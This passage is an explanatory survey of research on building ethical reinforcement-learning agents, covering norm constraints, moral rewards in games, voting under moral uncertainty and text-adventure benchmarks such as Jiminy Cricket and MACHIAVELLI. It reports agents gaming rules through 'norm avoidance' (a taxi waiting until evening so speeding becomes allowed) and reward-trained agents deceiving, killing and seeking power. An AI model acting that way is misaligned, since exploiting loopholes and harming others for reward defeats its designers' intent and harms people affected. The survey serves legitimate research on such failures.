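For the medicine robot, the rule could be "with probability at least 0.9, deliver the medicine without stealing". This resembles the budget of 0.1, except that the robot can't steal at random, because Makarova and Abbas consider only policies that always do the same thing in the same situation. As written, the rule would still allow the robot to steal whenever the shop is crowded, if that happens on one trip in ten. The algorithm is stricter, because it applies the threshold again in every situation where the robot can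 still satisfy the rule. Stealing in the crowded shop would leave no chance of an honest delivery, so the algorithm removes that option.

Makarova and Abbas prove that without random exploration, the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the rule and cannot be improved by any permitted change of action in a single situation. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require changing the actions in two situations at once. They tested the algorithm in two environments small enough to check every possible policy. With four situations, it found the best permitted policy for both of the rules they tried. With six, it got stuck at a return of 26.03 for one rule, although 78.71 was possible. Random exploration helped, but for the rule about the hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the most successful exploration setting. Agents outside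 the laboratory face far more than six situations, and their designers rarely know the probabilities that the algorithm needs.

### Exceptions, and how an agent can misuse them

Most rules have exceptions, so Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, lets different parties argue about whether a rule applies. A panel of software advisers acts as the learning agent's conscience, as Jiminy Cricket does for Pinocchio. Each adviser holds the arguments of one stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police. After every action, the system works out which arguments apply and which defeat others. If a violation still stands, the agent receives −1 on its violation score. The agent learns to choose actions by strict priority.

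For example, a rule forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop to pick up passengers, which defeats the rule. The police reply that there is a parking spot nearby, which defeats the company's argument, so the rule applies. To settle a debate, the system accepts every argument that no other argument attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats these steps with the remaining arguments.

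Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO with a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid, with rules against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi committed no violations and scored 77 out of 79. It also kept to the speed limit when the experimenters switched an exception off at random. In a layout with a shortcut across the pavement, a version allowed one violation took the shortcut and scored higher than the strict version.

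In another version of the task, the taxi lost no points for waiting before it picked up its passenger. It got the maximum score, again without a violation, but did so by waiting until evening. Passengers counted as late in the evening, and lateness was an exception to the rule against speeding.

Alcaraz uses the term *norm avoidance* for cases where an agent escapes a rule by bringing about an exception, or by taking advantage of one it could have done without. Suppose the medicine robot may take medicine without paying if the patient's life is in danger. It could then wait until the patient is dangerously ill and take the medicine legally. If the delay reduces the return from 10 to 9, waiting is still better than paying, which returns 6. Strict priority doesn't prevent this, because neither waiting nor paying violates the rule.

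Alcaraz proposes a further score for exceptions the agent is responsible for, meaning those that another available action would have made less likely. The agent first minimises violations, then minimises its use of these exceptions, and only then maximises its task return. The medicine robot would then go back to paying. Other versions of the proposal deal with harder cases, such as a tram that becomes late by waiting at a busy stop for more people to board, and is then allowed to exceed its usual speed limit. A tram that waited for a legitimate purpose shouldn't be treated like one that waited only so that it could speed.

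### When the rules conflict

Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms for later work, and their algorithm can't start unless some policy satisfies the rule. Varys and colleagues settle one kind of conflict in advance by always giving written legal and safety rules precedence over social norms the system has learned from data.

The experiment used a simulated car that had to cross a junction where another vehicle had priority. Simulated human drivers took about 22 seconds. A car trained with only the written rules took 15 seconds, accelerating so hard that it didn't have to stop and wait. A car trained with only the learned norms accelerated more like the human drivers but didn't give way, and took 16 seconds. A car trained with both took about 22.5 seconds, and a statistical test could not distinguish its driving from that of the human drivers. This result required reputation to recover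 slowly after each violation. When it recovered faster, cars crossed in about 20 seconds. Because the human drivers were simulated, the experiment shows that the method can reproduce a known pattern of driving, but not that real drivers would find the car considerate.

Putting law above custom doesn't help when two rules of the same rank conflict. Suppose the medicine robot has lost its money, and its rules forbid both stealing and leaving the patient without medicine, so it must break one of them. If the system only counts violations, the two options tie, and under strict priority it then picks the one with the higher task return. The robot steals, even though nobody decided that theft was the lesser wrong.

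To avoid this, Alcaraz suggests ranking the norms or giving them weights. If the ban on theft ranks higher, the robot returns without the medicine. With weights, several minor violations can outweigh a serious one, which a ranking never allows. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) uses weights more flexibly. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. It looks for the policy with the lowest total weight of violations. The robot steals the medicine if theft has a weight of 3 and leaving the patient without medicine has a weight of 5, but not if the designers swap the weights.

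## Choosing which ethical view to reward

Giving theft a weight of 3 and an untreated patient a weight of 5, as in the last example, means taking a side in ethics. Someone who judges actions by their results would probably accept those weights, but someone who thinks stealing is always wrong would want them reversed. Philosophers have argued about such cases for centuries, but someone has to choose a reward before an agent can start training.

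### Moral theories as rewards

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) turned several moral theories into rewards and had the resulting agents play simple games against each other. The best known of these games is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Whatever the other does, a player earns one point more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

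A selfish agent's reward is its own points. The moral agents have other rewards:

- *Utilitarian*: both players' points added together. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total.
- *Duty-based*: −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Philosophers call theories that judge actions by rules *deontological*.
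- *Equality*: 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the two players' points.
- *Kindness*: 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the other player does.

Equality and kindness stand for virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. If the other player cooperated in the previous round, the rewards for the current round are:

| Current round | Selfish | Utilitarian | Duty-based | Equality | Kindness |
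|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Agent cooperates, other defects | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Agent defects, other cooperates | 4 | 5 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

The utilitarian agent gains a point by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The equality agent gets the same reward when both defect as when both cooperate, so its reward does not favour mutual cooperation, even though that is better for both players.

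Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated every pairing 100 times. By the end, the utilitarian, duty-based and kindness agents always cooperated with each other. The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone and exploited those three in every run, earning 4 points a round while its partner earned 1. The utilitarian agent still got a higher reward by cooperating, because its reward was the two players' combined points, which would have fallen from 5 to 4 if it had also defected.

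The duty-based agent's continued cooperation with the selfish agent is harder to explain. Once the other player has defected, the duty-based agent's reward is 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so the rule gives it no incentive to keep cooperating. It may do so simply because of how the program settles ties. None of the rewards encouraged agents to punish defectors. Such punishment might have taught the selfish agent to cooperate, but Tennant and colleagues leave norms of this kind for later work.

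The equality agent protected itself, since it always ended up defecting against the selfish agent. But it also defected against a copy of itself in half of the runs, and exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. With much longer training it slowly learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues also tried an equal mixture of equality and kindness, but the resulting agent behaved like the kindness agent and was just as easy to exploit.

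Changing the game improved the selfish agent's behaviour without any moral reward. In the *stag hunt*, two players who cooperate get 5 points each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. Here the selfish agent and the more cooperative moral agents ended up cooperating in over 55% of runs, compared with none in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Do the lessons carry over?

These agents stored a value for each move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so what they learned could not apply to other games. A language model might do better because it can read a description of any game. In 2024 the same three researchers fine-tuned a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with utilitarian and duty-based rewards. The model learned moral strategies, even when earlier training had made it selfish, and some of these strategies carried over to other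 games with two players and two choices.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the model had learned a general moral outlook. A model could pass such tests by learning only to pick the cooperative entry in a small payoff table, without learning anything about promises or patients. The rewards also depended only on the model's final choice, which makes it hard to know how the model reached that choice.

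Behaviour in one game is a poor guide even to behaviour in another game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in the prisoner's dilemma and in a *public goods game*, in which players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. In some versions, the most profitable choice meant breaking a contract or violating someone's privacy. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, possibly because players can pay part of a contribution into a pot but can't partly cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

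The best evidence that moral training on games can affect behaviour elsewhere comes from *Pedagogical Games* (2026), which trained a language model only on games described in numbers, without moral language. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, not on two-player games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the difficulty of the games had to suit the model. Designers therefore can't assume that such training will carry over. A drop in harmful actions also doesn't show which ethical view the model learned, since utilitarian, duty-based and kindness rewards all discourage most harm.

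### Dividing belief between theories

A designer who isn't sure which ethical theory is right can divide their confidence among several. Philosophers call the share given to each theory its *credence*, and the general problem *moral uncertainty*. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents to act on such credences.

Their examples are versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one person instead. A utilitarian reward counts everyone who gets hurt, so it gives −1 for diverting the trolley and −5 for doing nothing. A duty-based reward counts only harm that the agent causes, so it gives −1 for diverting and 0 for doing nothing.

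The obvious approach is to average the rewards, weighted by credence, but the result depends on how the designer scales each theory's rewards. With 50% credence in each theory, diverting scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1 and doing nothing scores 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.5, so the agent diverts the trolley. However, the duty-based theory gives no basis for scoring a violation at −1. If the designer uses −10 instead, the theory still ranks the two actions the same way, but diverting now scores −5.5 and the agent does nothing. To fix the scale, someone would have to decide how many injured people are as bad as one broken rule, a comparison that a strict believer in duty would reject.

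Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use voting to make each theory's influence depend on its credence and not on its numerical scale. In their first method, *Nash voting*, a separate learner represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The program multiplies each learner's votes by its theory's credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

This method turned out to be bad at compromise. In one version of the problem, the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, and diverting the trolley hits two people:

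| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian reward | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Duty-based reward | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting is the second-best choice under both theories, but the agent almost never chose it. Each learner spends its whole budget on its favourite action, so the agent pushes the man if utilitarianism has 51% of the credence and does nothing if it has 49%. In the original problem, the method also ignores how much is at stake: if the duty-based theory has 51%, the agent does nothing whether the trolley is heading for two people or 200. The agent took the stakes into account somewhat better when it faced two dilemmas in a row on one budget, because the learners then had a reason to save votes for the more serious one.

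The second method, *variance voting*, takes the votes directly from the rewards the agent expects, so no learner can vote tactically. For each theory, it subtracts the average score from each action's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If the choice in the table is the only one the agent faces, the utilitarian votes are 0.98 for pushing, 0.39 for diverting and −1.37 for doing nothing. The duty-based votes are −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. With equal credences, the weighted totals are −0.20, 0.39 and −0.20, so the agent diverts the trolley. It makes the same choice whenever utilitarianism has between 25% and 75% of the credence.

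But under variance voting, the agent's choice can change when it gains an option that no theory favours. Suppose utilitarianism has 60% of the credence and a duty-based theory has 40%, ten people are on the track, and diverting the trolley would hit one. Then the agent diverts it. Now add a "doomsday" button, which scores −300 under the utilitarian reward and −10 under the duty-based one. The button increases the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one and ten injured people shrinks to 0.065 standard deviations. The duty-based difference between diverting and doing nothing shrinks only to 0.22. After weighting by credence, these come to about 0.04 and 0.09, so the agent does nothing and the trolley hits ten people.

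Better engineering can't remove all such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no voting rule based on rankings can meet three reasonable conditions at once: if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option must beat the other; irrelevant options must not change the result; and no single voter may always decide the result. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that designers must choose which flaw matters least for the task at hand.

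Credences may also need to change with the situation. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin if the blockade will last, but a small robot with little time can't reliably predict whether it will. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient, because that outcome is clear.

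They prove that this adjustment can make an agent reject an option that every theory prefers. In an invented example, utilitarianism scores two actions 10 and 8, and duty scores them 2 and 1, so both theories prefer the first action. With equal credence in each theory, the second action's average is 4.5. If the agent cuts utilitarianism's weight to a tenth of its original value for the first action only, and rescales the weights to add up to 1, the first action's average is about 2.7, so the agent chooses the second.

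Szabo and Modgil see this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault. But the reversal here depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the designer subtracts 10 from both utilitarian scores, the first action still scores 2 points higher under that theory, but the averages become 1.8 and −0.5, so the first action now has the higher average too. It makes sense to trust a calculation less when the facts are uncertain, but that shouldn't reverse a choice that every theory supports.

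### Doing the right thing for a reason

Knoks and Slavkovik's *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) distinguishes a right action from a *fitting* response, which is one made for the right reasons. In its example, two people give the same amount to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Both donations do equal good, but only the first is a fitting response. A reward that depends only on actions and outcomes is the same for both donors.

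A single moral reward also leaves out the separate reasons behind a verdict. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but passes a drowning child on the way. They ought to save the child, but the promise still counts, which is why they would apologise to the friend. An agent that records only a score of 90 for one action and 10 for the other can't explain why the apology is owed. Separate rewards for different values help, but Knoks and Slavkovik criticise the later work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for ranking values in a fixed order, because the relative importance of two reasons can change with the circumstances.

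Knoks and Slavkovik leave open whether reinforcement learning can produce moral behaviour. They argue that people can call an agent's policy moral if it does best on a reward that represents morality and is separate from the agent's own task. In their view, an experiment in which a version of the video-game character Pac-Man learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts fails this test, because the learned reward mixed avoiding ghosts with scoring points.

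Passing the test doesn't make the standard good. In a 2016 example called "Cake or Death", an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them, so it asks. If the answer is to kill them, killing earns the higher "ethical" reward and becomes the right action by that standard. Knoks and Slavkovik call the moral theory in this example very odd, but the mathematics doesn't exclude it.

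Lisa Dargasz's 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, makes a stronger objection. It argues that using rewards for ethics commits the designer to *consequentialism*, the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong. The objection applies even to the duty-based reward in the prisoner's dilemma, which depends on a rule and ignores the points, because the agent still maximises a sum of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would accept a penalty of 5 for betraying now if that prevented it from betraying in each of the next two rounds, since those penalties would total 4.5 + 4.05 = 8.55. A strict duty-based theory forbids betraying someone now, even to avoid two later betrayals.

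Rewards can also settle moral conflicts in ways nobody chose. Dargasz imagines a delivery robot that sees someone drowning while another person blocks the bridge it must cross to reach them. Suppose the robot gains 8 points for a rescue and loses 10 points for pushing someone into the water. If rushing across guarantees the rescue but has a 50% chance of pushing the other person in, the expected reward is 8 − 5 = 3, which is better than the 0 for doing nothing. At a 90% chance, it is 8 − 9 = −1. The robot will therefore rush across at any risk below 80%, although its designers may never have considered where that limit should be.

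Dargasz instead gives the robot explicit reasons, which work as follows:

1. The robot has rules that link facts to obligations, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, don't push them in".
2. If two obligations conflict, it follows the one with the higher priority.
3. A separate component makes sure that the robot acts on the result. It can block forbidden actions, or use a policy that reinforcement learning has trained to carry out rescues.
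4. When the robot ignores a reason or gets a priority wrong, a "moral judge", such as a group of people affected by the robot, tells it which reason it should have followed, and it updates its rules.

Reinforcement learning still teaches the robot how to rescue someone, but no longer determines whether it should. People can also see which reason led to an action and correct it directly. In simulated bridge worlds, a first version of the robot learned its rules from such feedback and acted on them. However, its priorities are the same in every context, so Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to fixed rankings applies here too. Most people would accept a small risk of pushing someone into the water to save a life, but not a near-certainty, whereas a fixed priority gives the same answer in both cases.

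One reply is that reliable conduct is enough. The person on the bridge cares whether the robot pushes them in, and a robot that never does so is no worse for having no reasons. This fits the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders's 2004 definition of a moral agent as anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil. Knoks and Slavkovik regard this as a choice about how to use the term, but agree that designers should reduce the harm even simple agents do, whatever people call them.

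Dargasz's position is closer to this reply than it first appears. Dargasz defines a trustworthy robot as one that is reliably competent and consistently willing to meet its obligations, but accepts that robots have no real motives. "Willingness" then means only that the program forces the robot to follow its rules, which is a kind of reliable conduct. The practical disagreement is therefore about how to make conduct reliable in untested situations. A rule about people in the water applies to every river, whereas a trained policy may have learned something specific to one bridge. But the rule is useful only if the robot recognises a person in the water, which it also has to learn.

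### Who should decide

None of these methods determines which values an agent should have. In their survey *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi expressly set aside the question of who should choose them. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking credences from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected, but the two sources could produce very different agents. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), choosing an ethical theory can push other schools of thought aside, especially because a few cultures dominate AI development. Combining theories doesn't avoid this risk, since someone still has to pick which parts to keep.

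Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that choosing which ethical view to reward is a political problem as well as a moral one. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about ethics and show no sign of stopping. Even if a designer found the true moral theory, many of the people living with the AI would have no reason to believe it and would see it as someone else's values. Gabriel therefore thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair, and he considers three ways to find them.

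The first is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus*. For example, a Christian, a Muslim and an atheist may all reject torture. Gabriel suggests human rights as a possible basis for worldwide agreement. However, people agree most easily on general principles, and a principle detailed enough to train a robot will usually have less support. Almost everyone accepts that both life and property deserve protection, but this doesn't settle whether the medicine robot should steal.

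Rawls also asked what principles people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own wealth, religion or place in society. This stops people from favouring themselves, but they could still disagree. Suppose (again with invented figures) that one AI system gives 99% of people a benefit of 100 and the rest nothing, while another gives everyone 60. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person behind the veil should choose the higher average, which favours the first system, with 99 against 60. Rawls argued for making the worst-off as well off as possible, which favours the second. The veil therefore doesn't settle the dispute between utilitarians and their critics.

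The third way is to combine people's actual views by voting or another method of *social choice*. This gives people a direct say, but a majority may vote to treat a minority badly. The result may also be inconsistent. Suppose three equal groups rank rules A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so whichever rule wins, most people would prefer another.

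Someone also has to decide who gets a vote. Children, future generations and animals can't answer a survey, and people in other countries may have to live with an AI system without being consulted. Companies that train chatbots on written principles have mostly made such decisions themselves. Even a fair procedure isn't neutral between all moral views, since a person who believes a religious authority should decide has no reason to accept a vote.

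The options a survey offers also affect the result. In the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers have proposed inferring people's values from such answers and combining them into a reward. Szabo and Modgil give the example of a car in a narrow tunnel that must either hit three pedestrians or crash into the wall and kill its passenger. Suppose most people say it should hit the wall. A real tunnel may be wide enough for the car to scrape along the side instead, which might injure the passenger and would seriously injure one pedestrian. The survey didn't offer this option, and people who had seen it might no longer think the car must sacrifice its passenger.

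## Testing ethical conduct in text games

However people choose an agent's values, researchers need to check whether the agent acts on them. Trolley problems and payoff tables offer too few choices to show how an agent behaves over a long task, so researchers have returned to games, this time text adventures. In these games, the player reads a description of a scene, chooses an action and earns points for progress in the story. The player can often lie, steal or kill without losing points. If researchers record harm separately, they can train an agent on the points alone and measure how much harm it does to get them.

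### A moral record for 25 adventures

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built such a record for 25 text adventures that the company Infocom made in the 1980s. Their test, Jiminy Cricket, has 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. Students learned Infocom's programming language, spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, and marked every place where something morally significant happens, so the record covers anything a player could do in the games.

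Each mark shows whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder rates 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The students marked an action if it mattered under any of five moral traditions, including law, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. They labelled it bad if any aspect of it was bad, even if something else might justify it, so a killing counts as harm whatever the reason.

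The games' points often conflict with the moral labels on actions. A player can earn points for killing a lizard gruesomely but gets none for helping an old man. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The agent that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on these games had two parts. A small language model, GPT-2, proposed commands, and reinforcement learning estimated the return from each one, written Q. To steer the agent, they added a second language model trained on everyday moral judgements. It rated each command as a short sentence, such as "I drop nest." The agent then chose the command with the highest adjusted value:

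Q′ = Q − 10 if the immorality rating is above a threshold, and Q′ = Q otherwise

Suppose the agent expects a return of 4 from killing a guard and 1 from sneaking past. A penalty of 10 lowers the value of killing to −6, so the agent sneaks past. A penalty this large effectively bans actions that cross the threshold, unless every option does. This technique is called *policy shaping* because it changes the agent's choices directly, without changing the reward.

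In the results below, harm is the total seriousness of the bad actions that affected others in one attempt at a game.

| Player | Share of available points | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of proposed commands | 0.88% | 2.75 |
| Trained on points | 3.68% | 3.13 |
| The same, steered by the moral model | 3.64% | 1.90 |
| The same, steered by the students' marks | 3.52% | 0.13 |
| Expert walkthrough | 100% | 14.12 |

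Steering with the moral model reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of points, and harm fell in 22 of the 25 games. (The figures in the paper's text, 64% and 23 games, don't match its tables.) Taking points away for immoral actions worked less well. Even when the students' marks determined the deductions, harm fell only to 1.26.

But these agents were very poor players. They earned less than 4% of the points, even though Hendrycks and colleagues started them at five different stages of each game so that they would see more of it. The expert walkthroughs avoid most unnecessary harm, yet their harm total is still 14.12, so finishing the games requires a good deal of harm. The experiment shows that a conscience barely lowers the score of an agent that mostly wanders about, but it can't show how much one would lower the score of an agent good enough to reach the scenes where harm earns points.

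### Counting what an action leads to

The moral model also evaluated each command without its context. In one scene from Zork I, the player is up a tree, holding a bird's nest with a jewelled egg in it. Dropping the nest counts as harm, but the text "I drop nest." leaves out the egg and the height.

Even a correct judgement of a single action can lead the agent astray. Suppose that stealing a key would let the player avoid fighting three guards. An agent that never steals ends up with three violations instead of one. Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, therefore trained a separate network, M, to estimate the harm still to come. The network learns to match

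c + γM(next scene, next action)

where c is 1 if the current action is immoral and 0 if not. This has the same form as the Bellman equation, with harm in place of reward. If γ is 0.9 and the fights come one after another, fighting the guards costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while stealing the key costs 1. The agent then maximises its points subject to a limit on this estimate, using the Lagrangian method described earlier.

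Li and colleagues tested the method on a few of the Jiminy Cricket games, with three runs each. In Zork I and The Witness, the constrained agent did much less harm than an unconstrained one but earned fewer points. In Suspect, it did less harm and earned the same number of points. The initial size of the penalty also affected the outcome less than it did when the penalty was fixed.

However, Li and colleagues trained the harm network on the students' marks, which Hendrycks and colleagues had meant only for evaluation. The agent learned to plan actions that avoided harms someone had already labelled, which is much easier than recognising new ones. They also didn't set out to compare the two methods directly, so it is unclear how much looking ahead helped.

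### Points against harm in MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is a larger test of the same kind. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a list of options, so even a weak agent can get through a story without solving puzzles. The test measures three kinds of conduct:

- *Violations*: the number of scenes in which the player does something wrong, from a list of 13 types that includes deception, stealing and killing.
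- *Disutility*: the number of scenes in which the player's actions make other characters worse off.
- *Power*: the player's total effect on the story's world through physical energy, money, well-being and social influence.

Researchers divide each total by the average for random play and multiply by 100, so a score of 150 means the total is 50% above that average.

According to Li and colleagues, language models such as GPT-4 labelled the scenes, with results comparable to human judgements. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the labels it used as the combined judgements of experts. Even if labels agree with people on average, individual ones can be odd. In an example from *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tested an automatic detector of misconduct, the power-seeking label goes to taking an afternoon nap rather than to pretending to be a rich person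 on a list, presumably because the measure counts gains in well-being. The definitions are also broad, so a white lie counts as deception.

Li and colleagues report that, in the original study, GPT-4 could play while following social norms but earned fewer points than an agent trained to earn them. Mujtaba and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten of the 30 test games with a smaller language model, Llama 2 7B. They trained a separate reinforcement learning agent for each game.

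| Player | Share of available points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained on points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8% | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2, told to be moral | 12.4% | 97 | 99 |

The agents trained to earn points scored about two and a half times as many as random play, but committed 62% more violations. Adding a penalty for harm during training removed about nine-tenths of those extra violations and lowered the score by only two percentage points, so most of the extra harm was unnecessary. Llama 2 did little more harm than random play, but it hardly scored higher either, so its results don't show a capable agent behaving well.

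The 62% figure should be interpreted with care. The totals cover a whole playthrough, so an agent whose story lasts longer has more chances both to score and to do wrong. The results also vary widely between games. The agents trained on points averaged 142 for deception, with a standard deviation of 139 across the ten games.

The games' writers also decided which actions are rewarded. Some scenes require a violation before the player can progress or unlock an achievement. Mujtaba and colleagues chose the ten games, which include *Undercover Agent* and *Trials of the Thief-Taker*, to cover different kinds of wrongdoing. If an agent learns to spy in a story about a spy, that isn't evidence that seeking reward leads to spying in general. The results do show that training on points doesn't discourage an agent from wrongdoing that earns them.

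### Steering an agent after training

Mujtaba and colleagues also tried to improve agents without retraining them. They trained classifiers to recognise each kind of wrongdoing in a scene's options, then mixed the classifiers' preferences with the agent's own:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

Here π(a) is the final probability of action a, and α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the agent would lie with probability 0.9, while a classifier that disfavours deception gives lying a probability of 0.02. The agent then lies 46% of the time when α is 0.5 and about 20% of the time when α is 0.8.

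| Strength of steering (α) | Share of available points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| 0.2 | 19.2% | 106 | 103 |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |

Each row with steering averages over agents that each avoided one kind of conduct. The effect on the targeted conduct can be much larger than the average effect. At full strength, steering against killing reduced killing from 162 to 50, and steering against deception reduced deception from 142 to 65.

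The penalty gave a much better trade-off between points and violations than Mujtaba and colleagues' method, although they emphasise that their method produced fewer violations during training. With α at 0.2, their method and the penalty both led to 106 violations, but the agent earned 19.2% of the points with their method and 27.7% with the penalty.

When no option in a scene is harmful, a classifier gives them all similar scores, which the formula turns into roughly equal probabilities. The agent then makes some of its choices at random, and at full strength it makes nearly all of them that way. This would explain why its points fell to the level of random play. Steering seems to have caused the same problem in the agents that had already trained with a penalty. With α at 0.2, their share of the points dropped from 27.7% to 18.3%, but violations fell only from 106 to 104.

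False alarms make this worse. The classifiers caught about 90% of the wrongdoing on average but also flagged many innocent actions. For stealing, the published accuracy figures imply that only about one in sixteen flagged actions was theft. Agents that killed less also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to killing in the stories.

Steering after training usefully lets designers change the target at any time, but anyone else who controls the system can change it too. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the steering on agents trained with a penalty, deception rose from 98 to 162.

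*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) applied the method outside fiction, to agents that defend computer networks, and found a similar trade-off. Steering at full strength made the agents follow the chosen priorities most closely but lowered the reward they earned. Changing the reward function during training caused a smaller loss and often did best at limiting the damage from attacks.

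### How recent language models play

Current language models play text adventures far better than the agents of 2021. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave these models up to 500 steps in each of the 25 Infocom games, with and without the official hint booklets. They measured progress by the main puzzles and milestones a model had passed, and harm by adding up the severity of its harmful actions from the Jiminy Cricket record. The results aren't comparable with those from 2021 because the games ran longer and progress was measured differently.

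| Model | Progress with hints | Progress without hints | Harm with hints | Harm without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 37.8% | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 22.1 | 19.1 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.2% | 31.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 23.2% | 25.6 | 15.9 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 30.9% | 17.2 | 18.7 |

The amount of harm a model does depends on more than how much progress it makes. With hints, Grok 4 and o3 made nearly the same progress, but Grok 4 did almost twice as much harm. Hints also doubled o3's progress while its harm went down slightly.

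Much of the harm seems to come from models getting stuck. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 play without hints for 800 steps instead of 500, its progress rose only from 37.8% to 41.2%, but its harm rose from 17.2 to 26.2. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, progress rose by about two percentage points and harm more than doubled. Some of the harmful acts may have been experiments, since a player could return to any earlier point in the game. The models were also told to finish the game, and their instructions didn't mention ethics.

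Newer results exist for MACHIAVELLI, but they are harder to interpret. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* page, part of a public collection of AI tests, gives figures from June 2026 for all 30 test games, again with random play at 100:

| Model | Game score | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134 | 92 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 122 | 93 | 101 |

All three models committed slightly fewer violations than random play, but Haiku scored worse than random, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, came close to Sonnet on every measure. These results probably reflect the test more than the models' characters. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, by the developer who adapted the benchmark, explains that the model sees only the current scene, with no record of what it did before. It therefore can't remember and keep a promise, or carry out a long deception. Each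 model also played each game only once. The tests took place a day before the release of Claude Fable 5, so they include neither that model nor its successors.

Developers still use both tests to compare models. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a risk index that averages six measures, including MACHIAVELLI and harm in TextQuests. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score, 33.6 out of 100, but its behaviour in the games can't be determined from that score because the average also includes tests of biology, overconfidence and jailbreaking.

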